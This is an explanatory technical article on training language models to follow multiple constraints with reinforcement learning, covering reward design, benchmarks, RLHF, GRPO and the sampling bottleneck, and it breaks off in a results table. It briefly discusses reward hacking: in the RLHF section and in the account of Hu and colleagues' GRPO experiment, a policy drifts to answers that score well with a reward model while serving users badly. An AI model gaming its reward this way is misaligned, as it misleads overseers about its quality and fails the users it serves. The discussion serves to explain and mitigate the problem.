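# Reinforcement learning for constraint-following in language models and the sampling bottleneck

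## Constraints, human feedback and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Users usually give it requirements as well as a topic, such as a word limit, a table with two columns, a formal tone, or a keyword that must appear. Each requirement is a constraint, which an answer can meet or fail. Constraint-following is the ability to meet all the constraints in a request. Developers train much of this ability by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This training can reinforce only what the model writes, so if the model almost never writes an answer that meets every constraint, there is almost nothing to reinforce.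 This dependence on rare successes is the sampling bottleneck.

### One request and two ways to score it

Suppose a user asks which houseplant would survive in a dark flat and adds four constraints: fewer than 60 words, exactly three bullet points, a warm tone, and wording that suits someone who has never owned a plant. The model writes:

A snake plant will do very well in your flat! It copes with dim corners, needs water only every two or three weeks, and tolerates a missed watering. It also costs little.

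The answer is 35 words long, which is within the limit, but it has four bullet points, one too many. The tone is friendly and no gardening term needs explaining, so most readers would say it meets the last two constraints. It therefore meets three of the four.

The first two constraints are hard, because a short program can count words and bullets. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call a constraint hard if deterministic rules or code can verify it, and soft if checking it requires a judgement about meaning, as with style or coherence. Tone is the usual example of a soft constraint. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, cited "write with a funny tone" as an instruction with no clear standard. The checker is whatever decides whether an answer meets a constraint. For a hard constraint it is a program,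 and for a soft one it is usually a judge model, a second language model that receives the answer and the constraint and returns yes or no.

Training needs a single number per answer, so the verdicts have to be combined. Let $x$ be an instruction with $n$ constraints and $y$ an answer, and let $c_i(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it fails. The strict reward multiplies the verdicts and the partial-credit reward averages them:

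$$R_{\text{strict}}(x,y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}c_i(x,y)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{partial}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(x,y)$$

For the snake-plant answer, the strict reward is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 and the partial-credit reward is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

The strict reward is closer to what many users need. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) observe in *MDP-GRPO* that an answer that breaks a single constraint is often unusable in legal templates or machine-readable output. But the strict reward gives zero to both a near miss and gibberish. Partial credit separates the two, but an answer with the right three bullets and 70 words would also score 0.75, so the score doesn't show which constraint failed. Zhang and colleagues call this reward ambiguity.

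### How researchers measure constraint-following

Averaged over many prompts, the same two formulas serve to grade finished models. Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in this field.

The most popular benchmark is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues built from 25 types of hard constraint (such as a word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas) spread over 541 prompts. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model follows every constraint, which is the average of the strict reward. The instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints it follows. IFEval uses "strict" and "loose" differently, to describe how literally the scoring program reads the text. Under loose scoring, an answer also passes if it would pass after the program removes asterisks used for bold type, or the first or last line, where models tend to put remarks like "Sure, here it is".

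Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to those 25 types. They built IFBench, whose 300 prompts use 58 types that IFEval lacks, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. FollowBench, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), has 820 instructions and covers both soft and hard constraints. It starts from a plain request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five, so that users can see at which step a model begins to fail. MulDimIF, by Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), contains 9,106 instructions that code can check, including 1,200 for testing. They are sorted by constraint category, by difficulty, and by whether the prompt conveys the constraints through examples, in a list or in running text. *AdvancedIF* (2025) introduced a benchmark of complex instructions, many of them spread over several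 turns of conversation. Human annotators supplied the data, and rubrics (lists of criteria) guide the scoring.

Scores that depend on a judge model are hard to compare between papers. Jiang and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4 as the judge for FollowBench. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 as their judge, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports FollowBench results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A difference of a few points between two such papers could come from the judge alone. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, because the same judge scores every model.

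### Training on human preferences

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token of web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this objective differs from following a user's instructions. To address the mismatch, they trained InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became the field's standard method. Earlier researchers had used human preferences to train simulated robots, Atari players and text summarisers. Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to the whole range of requests that customers were sending to a general-purpose model.

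The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next come comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score $r(x,y)$, by minimising the following quantity over the pairs:

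$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would choose one answer over the other. With a gap of 0, either choice is equally likely, and with a gap of 1, the person would choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

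In the last step the reward model stands in for the contractors. The language model, now called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for acting, answers about 31,000 new prompts that carry no human labels. Each answer drawn from the policy is a sample. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y\mid x)}$$

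where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows when the policy writes answers that its starting point would have found improbable, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues included it because a reward model is only an approximation fitted to a limited set of comparisons. A policy that wanders far enough from familiar text can find answers that score well and serve the user badly, which is reward hacking.

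Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and they found that the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more often. But Ouyang and colleagues reported that the models still performed worse when an instruction contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or a single difficult one, such as writing a summary in a specified number of sentences.

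### Why checkers took over from preference scores

Preference scores are part of the problem because they combine accuracy, tone, helpfulness and obedience into one number. If a prompt sets a limit of 60 words, a contractor may well prefer a lively answer of 64 words to a dull one of 58, and that choice gives a reward model trained on it no evidence that the limit is binding. The scores are also noisy. Contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted their choices with 72% accuracy, or 70% for contractors whose data the models had not seen. These figures concern overall preference, so they do not measure how often a reward model overlooks a broken word limit. But a program can count words exactly, and that precision is lost when the count is judged through a preference on which contractors sometimes disagree.

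Pyatkin and colleagues later found that training a model on constraints made it better at following them but lowered its grades for answering the underlying request. GPT-4.1 assigned these grades by judging the model's answers against the prompts with the constraints deleted.

*Tülu 3* (2024), by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, gave the change to checkers its now familiar form and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method keeps the objective of human-feedback training, including the penalty for drift, but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives 10 points if a program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. The other 14,973 combined ordinary instructions with constraints from the IFEval list, and each constraint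 type had its own checking program. For the model with 8 billion parameters, this final stage raised the IFEval score only slightly, from 81.1 to 82.4, and the training had covered the constraint types tested.

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding the reward model's score to the program's verdict on grade-school mathematics. The combination gave noisier results than the verdict alone, so they dropped it. They still used the reward model in a minor role, to initialize an auxiliary network in the training algorithm. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues argue more generally that rule-based checks need no expensive preference labels and avoid the biases of learned judges.

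That case covers only hard constraints. A short program cannot recognise a warm tone, so researchers turned to judge models for soft constraints, which make mistakes too. Researchers have also brought back preference scores to supplement constraint checks. Pyatkin and colleagues gave a bonus to answers that passed the constraint check and scored well with a general reward model, to discourage answers that satisfy the constraints but ignore the question.

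### From a score to an update

Whatever supplies the reward, the step that changes the model is much the same. The policy-gradient update, which Ronald Williams set out in 1992, draws answers from the policy, scores them, and shifts the model's parameters so that better-than-expected answers become more probable and worse-than-expected ones less probable. In symbols, the direction of the shift is

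$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that would make answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is how much better the answer scored than some baseline, and its sign and size set the direction and strength of the update. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ with its subscript means an average over answers that the policy itself draws, and this reliance on the policy's own samples creates the sampling bottleneck. An excellent answer with a probability of one in a million contributes to the average in theory, but it will almost certainly never appear in a training run that draws a few samples per prompt.

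The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an update to the answer's probability acts on every token in it. In the simplest version, each token receives the same advantage. If the snake-plant answer scores below the baseline, the update pushes down the probabilities of both the extra fourth bullet and the friendly opening line.

The baseline can come from several places. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT and Tülu 3, estimates it with a value model, a second network that predicts the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy and costs a great deal of memory and computation. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of samples for the same prompt and lets the group supply its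 own baseline. The advantage of sample $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $d$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{d}$$

Suppose the policy answers the houseplant request four times. One sample meets all four constraints, two meet three, and one meets two. With the strict reward, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. With partial credit, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.18.

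| Constraints met | Strict reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

Both rewards push the policy towards the first sample, but the strict reward discourages the near misses as much as the worst answer, while partial credit neither encourages nor discourages them. Without the successful sample, the remaining scores under the strict reward would all be 0. Every deviation from the mean would then be 0, and the prompt would give GRPO no learning signal. This case is known as a zero-variance group.

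Dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantage of a success, especially when successes are rare. If a share $p$ of the group succeeds under the strict reward, each success receives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A lone success gets 1.73 among four samples and 2.65 among eight, compared with 0.75 and 0.88 without the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the division as a bias towards prompts whose samples nearly all score alike, and notes that some researchers remove it. It adds that removing it gives less weight to prompts with many failures and a few successes, from which the model may learn the most.

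GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on how far one round of updates can move the policy, along with a penalty for drift. Group sizes vary widely. The DeepSeek researchers drew 64 samples per mathematics question, Pyatkin and colleagues drew 16 for most of their constraint training, and Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues mostly used 8. A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but generating it takes proportionally more computation.

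### Learning from answers collected beforehand

Two common training methods avoid sampling from the policy during training altogether. Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of the InstructGPT recipe, raises the probability of each token in a given good answer. That answer can come from a person or a stronger model, so the policy need not be capable of finding it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, works from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, like those used to fit a reward model, but trains the policy on them directly. It minimises

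$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the change in the policy's log-probability since the start of training. Minimising it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The method takes little compute because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling. When Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with PPO for general preference training, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two and had slightly lower average scores.

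Correct answers to prompts with constraints are scarce, and taking them from stronger models only partly solves the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues gathered answers from five existing models to prompts with up to five constraints, then paired answers that met every constraint with answers that broke at least one. The best of the five models met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, did so on 21%. Of all the fully correct answers, 54% were for prompts with a single constraint and 2% for prompts with five. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, so adding more models helped less than one might hope.

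The researchers then trained the same starting models on the same prompts with DPO and with GRPO. When the starting model had only been through supervised fine-tuning, DPO scored 76.9 on IFEval and GRPO scored 85.8. When it had already been trained with DPO on general preferences, the scores were 79.7 and 89.7. The two methods differed in both the training objective and the source of the answers, so the comparison cannot show which accounts for the gap. GRPO's advantage was much smaller on the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench, at 3.4 points with the first starting model and 1.3 with the second.

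## Why successful samples are scarce and what happens without them

A model can be fairly good at every constraint in a request and still almost never meet them all, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a policy meets each of $n$ constraints with probability $q$, and meeting one has no bearing on meeting another. The probability that an answer meets every constraint, and so earns a strict reward of 1, is

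$$p=q^n$$

With $q=0.6$ and $n=6$, $p$ is 4.7%, so the policy needs about 21 samples on average to produce one success. A group of $G$ samples contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$, which is 68% for groups of eight, 47% for groups of 16 and 5% for groups of 64. The probability of at least one success in $k$ samples, $1-(1-p)^k$, is called pass@k. The table keeps $q$ at 0.6 and varies the number of constraints.

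| Constraints | Chance of full success | Samples per success | Groups of 8 with none | Groups of 16 with none | Groups of 64 with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.7 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 22% | 4.6 | 14% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 21 | 68% | 47% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 165 | 95% | 91% | 68% |

Larger groups don't reduce the average number of samples needed per success. Sixty-four samples contain three successes on average, whether they all answer one prompt or are split evenly between eight. A single group of 64 has a 95% chance of containing at least one success, while eight groups of 8 include an average of 2.5 groups with at least one.

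Because the success rates for individual constraints multiply, $p$ also rises quickly as $q$ increases. With six constraints, raising $q$ from 0.6 to 0.7 increases $p$ from 4.7% to 11.8%, and raising it to 0.8 increases $p$ to 26%. So a modest improvement on individual constraints can turn a prompt with almost no successes into one with many, but that improvement is hard to get from a reward given only for complete success.

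### Constraints that differ or depend on one another

Real constraints vary in difficulty. If constraint $i$ has its own success rate $q_i$, the formula becomes $p=q_1q_2\cdots q_n$, and one hard constraint can make $p$ very small even when the others are easy. With five constraints at 90% and one at 1%, $p$ is 0.6%, or one success in about 170 samples. Raising the average rate of 75% to the sixth power would instead give 18%.

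Success rates in practice can be nearly this uneven. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of hard constraint. When a bulleted list was the only constraint, the models produced one 99% of the time, but they produced a sentence that correctly states its own word count only 22% of the time.

Independence is a simplification too. If a model meets each of six constraints 60% of the time, $p$ can be anywhere from 0 to 60%, depending on how the constraints are related. It is 60% if the same answers meet all six, and 0 if every answer breaks at least one.

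The zero case arises whenever two constraints conflict. No answer can avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone", so no amount of sampling will help. When a program combines constraints at random, conflicts quickly become more common as the number of constraints grows. The program that Vasileva used to build the test prompts rejected about 32% of the sets of four constraints as incompatible, and about 98% of the sets of twelve.

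Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) had to prune their constraints in a similar way for *When Instructions Multiply*. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, removing those that were hard to combine or that models rarely met even alone, and then checked each combination for conflicts. Even with this easier selection, every model they tested met all the constraints at once less often as their number rose from one to ten, while success on individual constraints fell much less. A set of training prompts that hasn't been pruned this way will contain more cases where $p$ is zero or close to it.

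Constraints can also succeed or fail together when they depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a wrong sentence count breaks every constraint based on the number of sentences. Vasileva measured how strongly pairs of constraints were linked with the coefficient φ, which is 0 when two yes-or-no outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. A few pairs reached about 0.5, but the average over 601 pairs was 0.067. Vasileva concludes that failures within an answer are nearly independent, and that only better performance on individual constraints can prevent the collapse.

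Even a correlation that small matters when several constraints have to hold together. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of constraints raises $p$ in the six-constraint example from 4.7% to about 8%, which is still low.

The success rate falls steeply as constraints are added, but less steeply than $p=q^n$ predicts. With eight constraints, the 15 models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, whereas raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%. Much of the gap probably comes from pooling strong and weak models. Two models that meet 80% and 2% of constraints average 41%, but the first alone would meet all eight on 17% of prompts. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to one policy on one prompt, but a poor one when $q$ is an average over many models.

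Other constraint-following tests show the same decline. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in Vasileva's test, fell below 50% full success at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues found that much smaller models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, had full success below 10% at four constraints before training. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions about code, reports that most of the advanced models scored below 50 with three or more instructions, and attributes the drop to the same multiplication.

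### Samples that repeat the same failure

The figures for groups also assume that each new sample is an independent chance to succeed. Vasileva tested this by drawing five answers per prompt from three models and counting a prompt as solved if any of the five met every constraint. Independent draws would have raised the success rate by as much as 51 to 54 percentage points, but the largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points. The five answers nearly always differed in wording but kept making the same mistakes.

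This makes groups without a success more common than the average success rate suggests. Suppose the average is still 4.7%, but half the prompts have no chance of success and the other half have a 9.3% chance. The share of groups of eight with no success rises only from 68% to 73%. For groups of 64, it rises from 5% to 50%, because extra samples never succeed on the impossible half.

Repeated mistakes also explain why partial credit doesn't remove ties. If a prompt had six independent constraints and each answer had a 60% chance of meeting each one, all eight answers in a group would meet the same number of constraints about once in 8,000 groups. Yet Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, who trained with partial credit, report that groups with equal rewards are frequent early in training. Such ties would be expected if a policy consistently meets some of a prompt's constraints and consistently fails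 the rest.

Experiments with larger groups have given mixed results. In constraint-following, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained two models with ordinary GRPO, using groups of four or eight samples. On their own test of prompts with several constraints, groups of eight raised full success from 21.6% to 24.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 28.6% to 29.0% for Gemma 2 2B.

The mathematics results show a similar spread. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (*P2O*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. With groups of 6, 8 and 12 attempts, its average scores on six benchmarks were 54.8, 54.9 and 54.7. They argue that more sampling can't help with a prompt on which every attempt fails.

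But group size mattered a great deal in another mathematics experiment, reported in *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The weakest starting model answered 3.4% of benchmark questions correctly. Training with groups of five raised its score to 5.6%, while training with groups of 16 raised it to 21.2%. A likely explanation is that the model had a small chance of solving many of its training problems, so a group of 16 samples could include a correct answer where a group of five usually didn't.

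### Why equal rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from

It takes two lines to prove that GRPO learns nothing from a zero-variance group. Suppose all $G$ samples receive the same reward $c$. Their mean is also $c$ and their standard deviation is 0. Implementations add a small positive number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so each advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{c-c}{0+\epsilon}=0$$

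The group's contribution to the update is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)=0$$

The result is zero for any value of $c$, whether all eight answers fail, all succeed or all earn 0.75 in partial credit. The penalty for drift still applies because it doesn't depend on the reward, so the prompt's only remaining effect is to pull the policy back towards its starting point.

Under the strict reward, a group is therefore informative only if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If samples succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

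$$P(\text{informative})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The term $p^G$ is the chance that every sample succeeds, and $(1-p)^G$ is the chance that every sample fails. For $p=4.7\%$, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 32% with groups of eight, 53% with groups of 16 and 95% with groups of 64. The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt with a 95.3% success rate wastes as many groups as one with a 4.7% rate. The waste matters less at 95.3%, because the policy has little left to learn from a prompt it nearly always satisfies.

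A training set usually mixes short and long lists of constraints, and zero-variance groups bias learning towards the short ones. With $q=0.6$ and groups of eight, 98% of groups are informative for single-constraint prompts, compared with 32% for six constraints and 5% for ten. The policy may improve quickly overall while getting almost no training signal from the prompts it handles worst.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, in mathematics, a model most needs to learn from the problems it can't yet solve, but these are also the most likely to produce groups of failed attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its starting version could reach.

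### Baselines that come from outside the group

*Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that any baseline computed from the group itself gives zero advantage when all the rewards are equal. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each answer with the whole training batch, which typically holds 1,024 samples or more from many prompts, so the advantage need not be zero when a group's rewards are equal.

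Suppose 10% of the answers in a batch succeed under the strict reward. The batch mean is then 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = +3.0, and each failure gets (0 − 0.1) / 0.3 = −0.33. Every answer in a group of eight failures now gets −0.33, so the update makes all eight less likely.

| Method | Where the baseline comes from | Advantage when all eight answers fail |
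|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Mean of the group | 0 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | Mean of the other seven answers | 0 |
| REINFORCE++ | Mean of the batch | −0.33 in this example |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Mean of the group, then scaling over the batch | 0 |
| PPO | A value model's prediction | Minus the predicted reward, in the simplest form |

Pushing down failures is a weak substitute for a success, and a short calculation shows how weak. Write $s(y)=\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for the change that makes answer $y$ more likely. Probabilities must always sum to 1, so the average of $s(y)$ over the policy's own answers is zero. Splitting that average into successes and failures gives

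$$p\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{success}]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{failure}]=0$$

and therefore

$$-\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{failure}]=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{success}]$$

On average, then, pushing down a failure moves the policy towards success, but only $p/(1-p)$ times as strongly as pushing up a success with an advantage of the same size. This ratio is about one-twentieth at $p=4.7\%$ and zero at $p=0$, where any movement from a particular group of failures is noise.

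Individual updates have the same limitation. When an update makes an answer less likely, other answers gain the probability it loses, but the reward doesn't specify which ones. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score per answer, the update raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability. Common alternatives gain most, and on a hard prompt those are mostly other failures. In a real network, answers share parameters, so the gains also depend on which answers resemble one another. If every houseplant answer runs to 70 words, lowering their probability doesn't favour 55-word answers over 90-word ones.

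Hu and colleagues found reasons to use each kind of baseline. On logic puzzles about who is lying, REINFORCE++ with the batch baseline averaged 62.1, compared with 55.7 for GRPO, and it scored higher on all the puzzles with four or more characters. The two methods also scale their advantages differently, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of how they treat failed groups.

For tasks in which a model calls tools over several turns, they recommend subtracting the group mean first, because a high proportion of failed samples can destabilise training. This version again assigns zero to every sample in an all-failed group. It averaged 24.1 on mathematics problems solved with Python tools, against 22.6 for GRPO, so its lead there can't have come from penalising all-failed groups.

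### Preference scores that rarely tie

A learned preference score, like the one used to train InstructGPT, almost always gives GRPO differences to compare, because the score is continuous and eight different answers will almost never receive exactly the same value. But those differences may have nothing to do with whether the answers satisfy the constraints.

Suppose four houseplant answers all exceed the 60-word limit, and a reward model gives them 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00. Subtracting the mean of 2.0025 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The strict reward would produce the same advantages if one answer met every constraint and the other three failed, so a difference of 0.01, which may be noise in the reward model, has the same effect as a real success.

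Dividing by the standard deviation is a problem because it removes the information about whether the original gap between rewards was large or trivial. Hu and colleagues describe this as an explosion of the advantage when rewards are nearly equal, but that overstates the size of the numbers, since an advantage in a group of $G$ can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model built from about 700,000 human preference pairs. Under GRPO, the training reward rose quickly, but the policy also drifted quickly from its starting point, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking. REINFORCE++, with only one sample per prompt, drifted less and scored almost the same on a chat benchmark (46.7, against 46.8 for GRPO). The experiment tested general chat, so it doesn't show how often preference scores mislead a model about explicit constraints.

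A continuous score can still help if it rises as answers come closer to meeting the constraints. For instance, if the reward model gives the highest score to the shortest of four overlong answers, repeated updates may shorten the policy's answers until one falls below the limit. But even a continuous score can't reinforce an answer that the policy hasn't sampled, so the policy has to reach that answer through small improvements that the score happens to reward.

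### What the failed samples cost

If a share $z$ of prompts produces no success, a researcher who wants a full batch of usable prompts must sample $1/(1-z)$ times as many. In the six-constraint example with groups of eight, $z$ is 68% and the factor is 3.1. Zhang, Han and colleagues, who proposed this measure, report that more than 35% of prompts gave no signal in training runs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a factor of at least 1.5. Their main comparison, on mathematics problems, gives somewhat lower shares of all-failed problems under GRPO, 34% for the smaller model and 24% for the larger.

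Zhang, Han and colleagues also compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO to see whether all-failed groups were linked to performance. At successive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), they recorded the share of problems on which every sample failed for each variant, and the variant's test score divided by the better of the two scores at that checkpoint. The correlation was −0.86, so the variant with more all-failed problems tended to have the lower relative score. They do not name the task behind this analysis. Their main experiments use competition mathematics, with a smaller set on programming and none on following constraints.

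The correlation is weak evidence that all-failed groups hold a model back. A weaker model naturally fails every attempt on more problems, so the two measurements partly capture the same thing. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble one another, which makes the evidence look more extensive than it is. The experimental evidence is stronger. The paper's method, Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization (AERO), spends extra samples on problems with no success so far, discards some of the surplus failures elsewhere, and adjusts the baseline for groups with equal rewards. It roughly halved the computation per step and matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's accuracy. AERO makes all these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the problems solved through extra sampling contributed.

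*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) gives the clearest account of the compute used in training for constraint-following. It breaks down a 500-step run of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

| Part of the run | GPU hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Generating samples | 1,160.7 | 76.8% |
| Updating the policy | 131.6 | 8.7% |
| Running an extra model that scores individual tokens | 117.9 | 7.8% |
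| Other work, such as communication between processors | 101.1 | 6.7% |
| Total | 1,511.3 | 100% |

The extra model is specific to the method in that paper. Without it, sampling would have taken 83% of the time. The processors spent almost nine hours generating answers for every hour they spent updating the policy. A group of failures takes as much processor time to generate as a group of the same length that includes a success, so discarding the failed group afterwards saves only the much shorter update.

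That balance depends on model size, answer length, hardware and software, so the 76.8% from one constraint-following run shouldn't be read as a general rate. In the mathematics runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, AERO shortened each step from 34.3 to 19.1 minutes, mainly by cutting update time by 61%. This implies that updates took longer than sampling in those runs.

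## Training on code-checked constraints at the Allen Institute for AI

In 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI applied GRPO to a large set of prompts whose constraints a program can check. They called the recipe IF-RLVR, where IF stands for instruction following, and later methods build on it. IF-RLVR uses a form of partial credit to ease the shortage of successful responses.

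### How IF-RLVR works

Each training prompt begins as an ordinary request from the data that Lambert and colleagues used to fine-tune Tülu 3. A program then appends one to $n$ constraints, using a list of known conflicts to avoid combining any that contradict each other. Most of the experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts.

The constraints include IFEval's 25 types, with a wider range of numbers and other settings than the benchmark uses. The rest come from IFTrain, 29 new types that the researchers wrote by hand, each with its own checking program. Many of the new types train basic skills such as counting and copying. The model might have to use a certain letter a set number of times, begin every sentence with a given word, put every word in square brackets, or copy the text between two character positions. A few types rule out a normal answer, including one that requires the model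 to repeat the request instead of answering it.

The reward is a weighted sum of the checkers' verdicts:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,c_i(x,y)$$

If every weight $w_i$ is 1, this is the number of constraints the answer meets, which is $n$ times the partial-credit reward. The factor $n$ cancels out in GRPO because it also multiplies the group's mean and standard deviation. For example, four samples that meet 5, 3, 3 and 1 of five constraints get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether their rewards are 5, 3, 3 and 1 or 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2.

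In the standard set-up, the policy generates 16 samples per prompt, each up to 2,048 tokens long. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

### Success rates of five models

The five models that supplied answers for the DPO comparison differed widely in how often they met every constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues also counted the answers that broke at most one constraint.

| Model | Met every constraint | Broke at most one |
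|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 26% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% | 44% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 15% | 35% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 10% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 16% |

The 100% for Qwen-72B is hard to believe, because it would mean that the model never broke two constraints in the same answer, even though it failed about three-quarters of the prompts. For the other four models, allowing one broken constraint more than doubles the success rate, so answers that broke exactly one constraint were at least as common as answers that broke none.

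The rates also fit the multiplication rule $p=q^n$ surprisingly well, with a single value of $q$ closely matching three measurements. Suppose the prompts were divided equally between one, two, three, four and five constraints, and a model met each constraint 44% of the time. Overall success would then be 15.5%, compared with the five models' average of 15.6%. Single-constraint prompts would account for 57% of the fully correct answers and five-constraint prompts for 2%, compared with measured shares of 54% and 2%. The equal division is an assumption, and the 44% was chosen to fit the measurements.

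At that rate, a response to a prompt with five constraints satisfies all of them 1.6% of the time, or about once in 61 samples. Under the strict reward, 77% of groups of 16 samples would contain no success.

### Why scarce successes hamper DPO

The preferred answer in each DPO pair had to meet every constraint, so if all five models failed on a prompt, it produced no training pair. If the models had failed independently, at least one would have succeeded on 58% of the prompts. The true figure must be lower because the models tended to succeed on the same prompts, but it can't be below 26%, the success rate of Qwen-72B alone. The prompts that did produce pairs were mostly easy, so DPO had few examples of how to satisfy a long list of constraints.

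This left 31,751 prompts for comparing DPO with GRPO. The scores below are for Tülu-3-8B-DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had general preference training. The last row is the main IF-RLVR model, which started from the same model but was trained on prompts that weren't filtered this way.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| DPO on 31,751 prompts | 79.7 | 29.3 |
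| GRPO on the same prompts | 89.7 | 30.6 |
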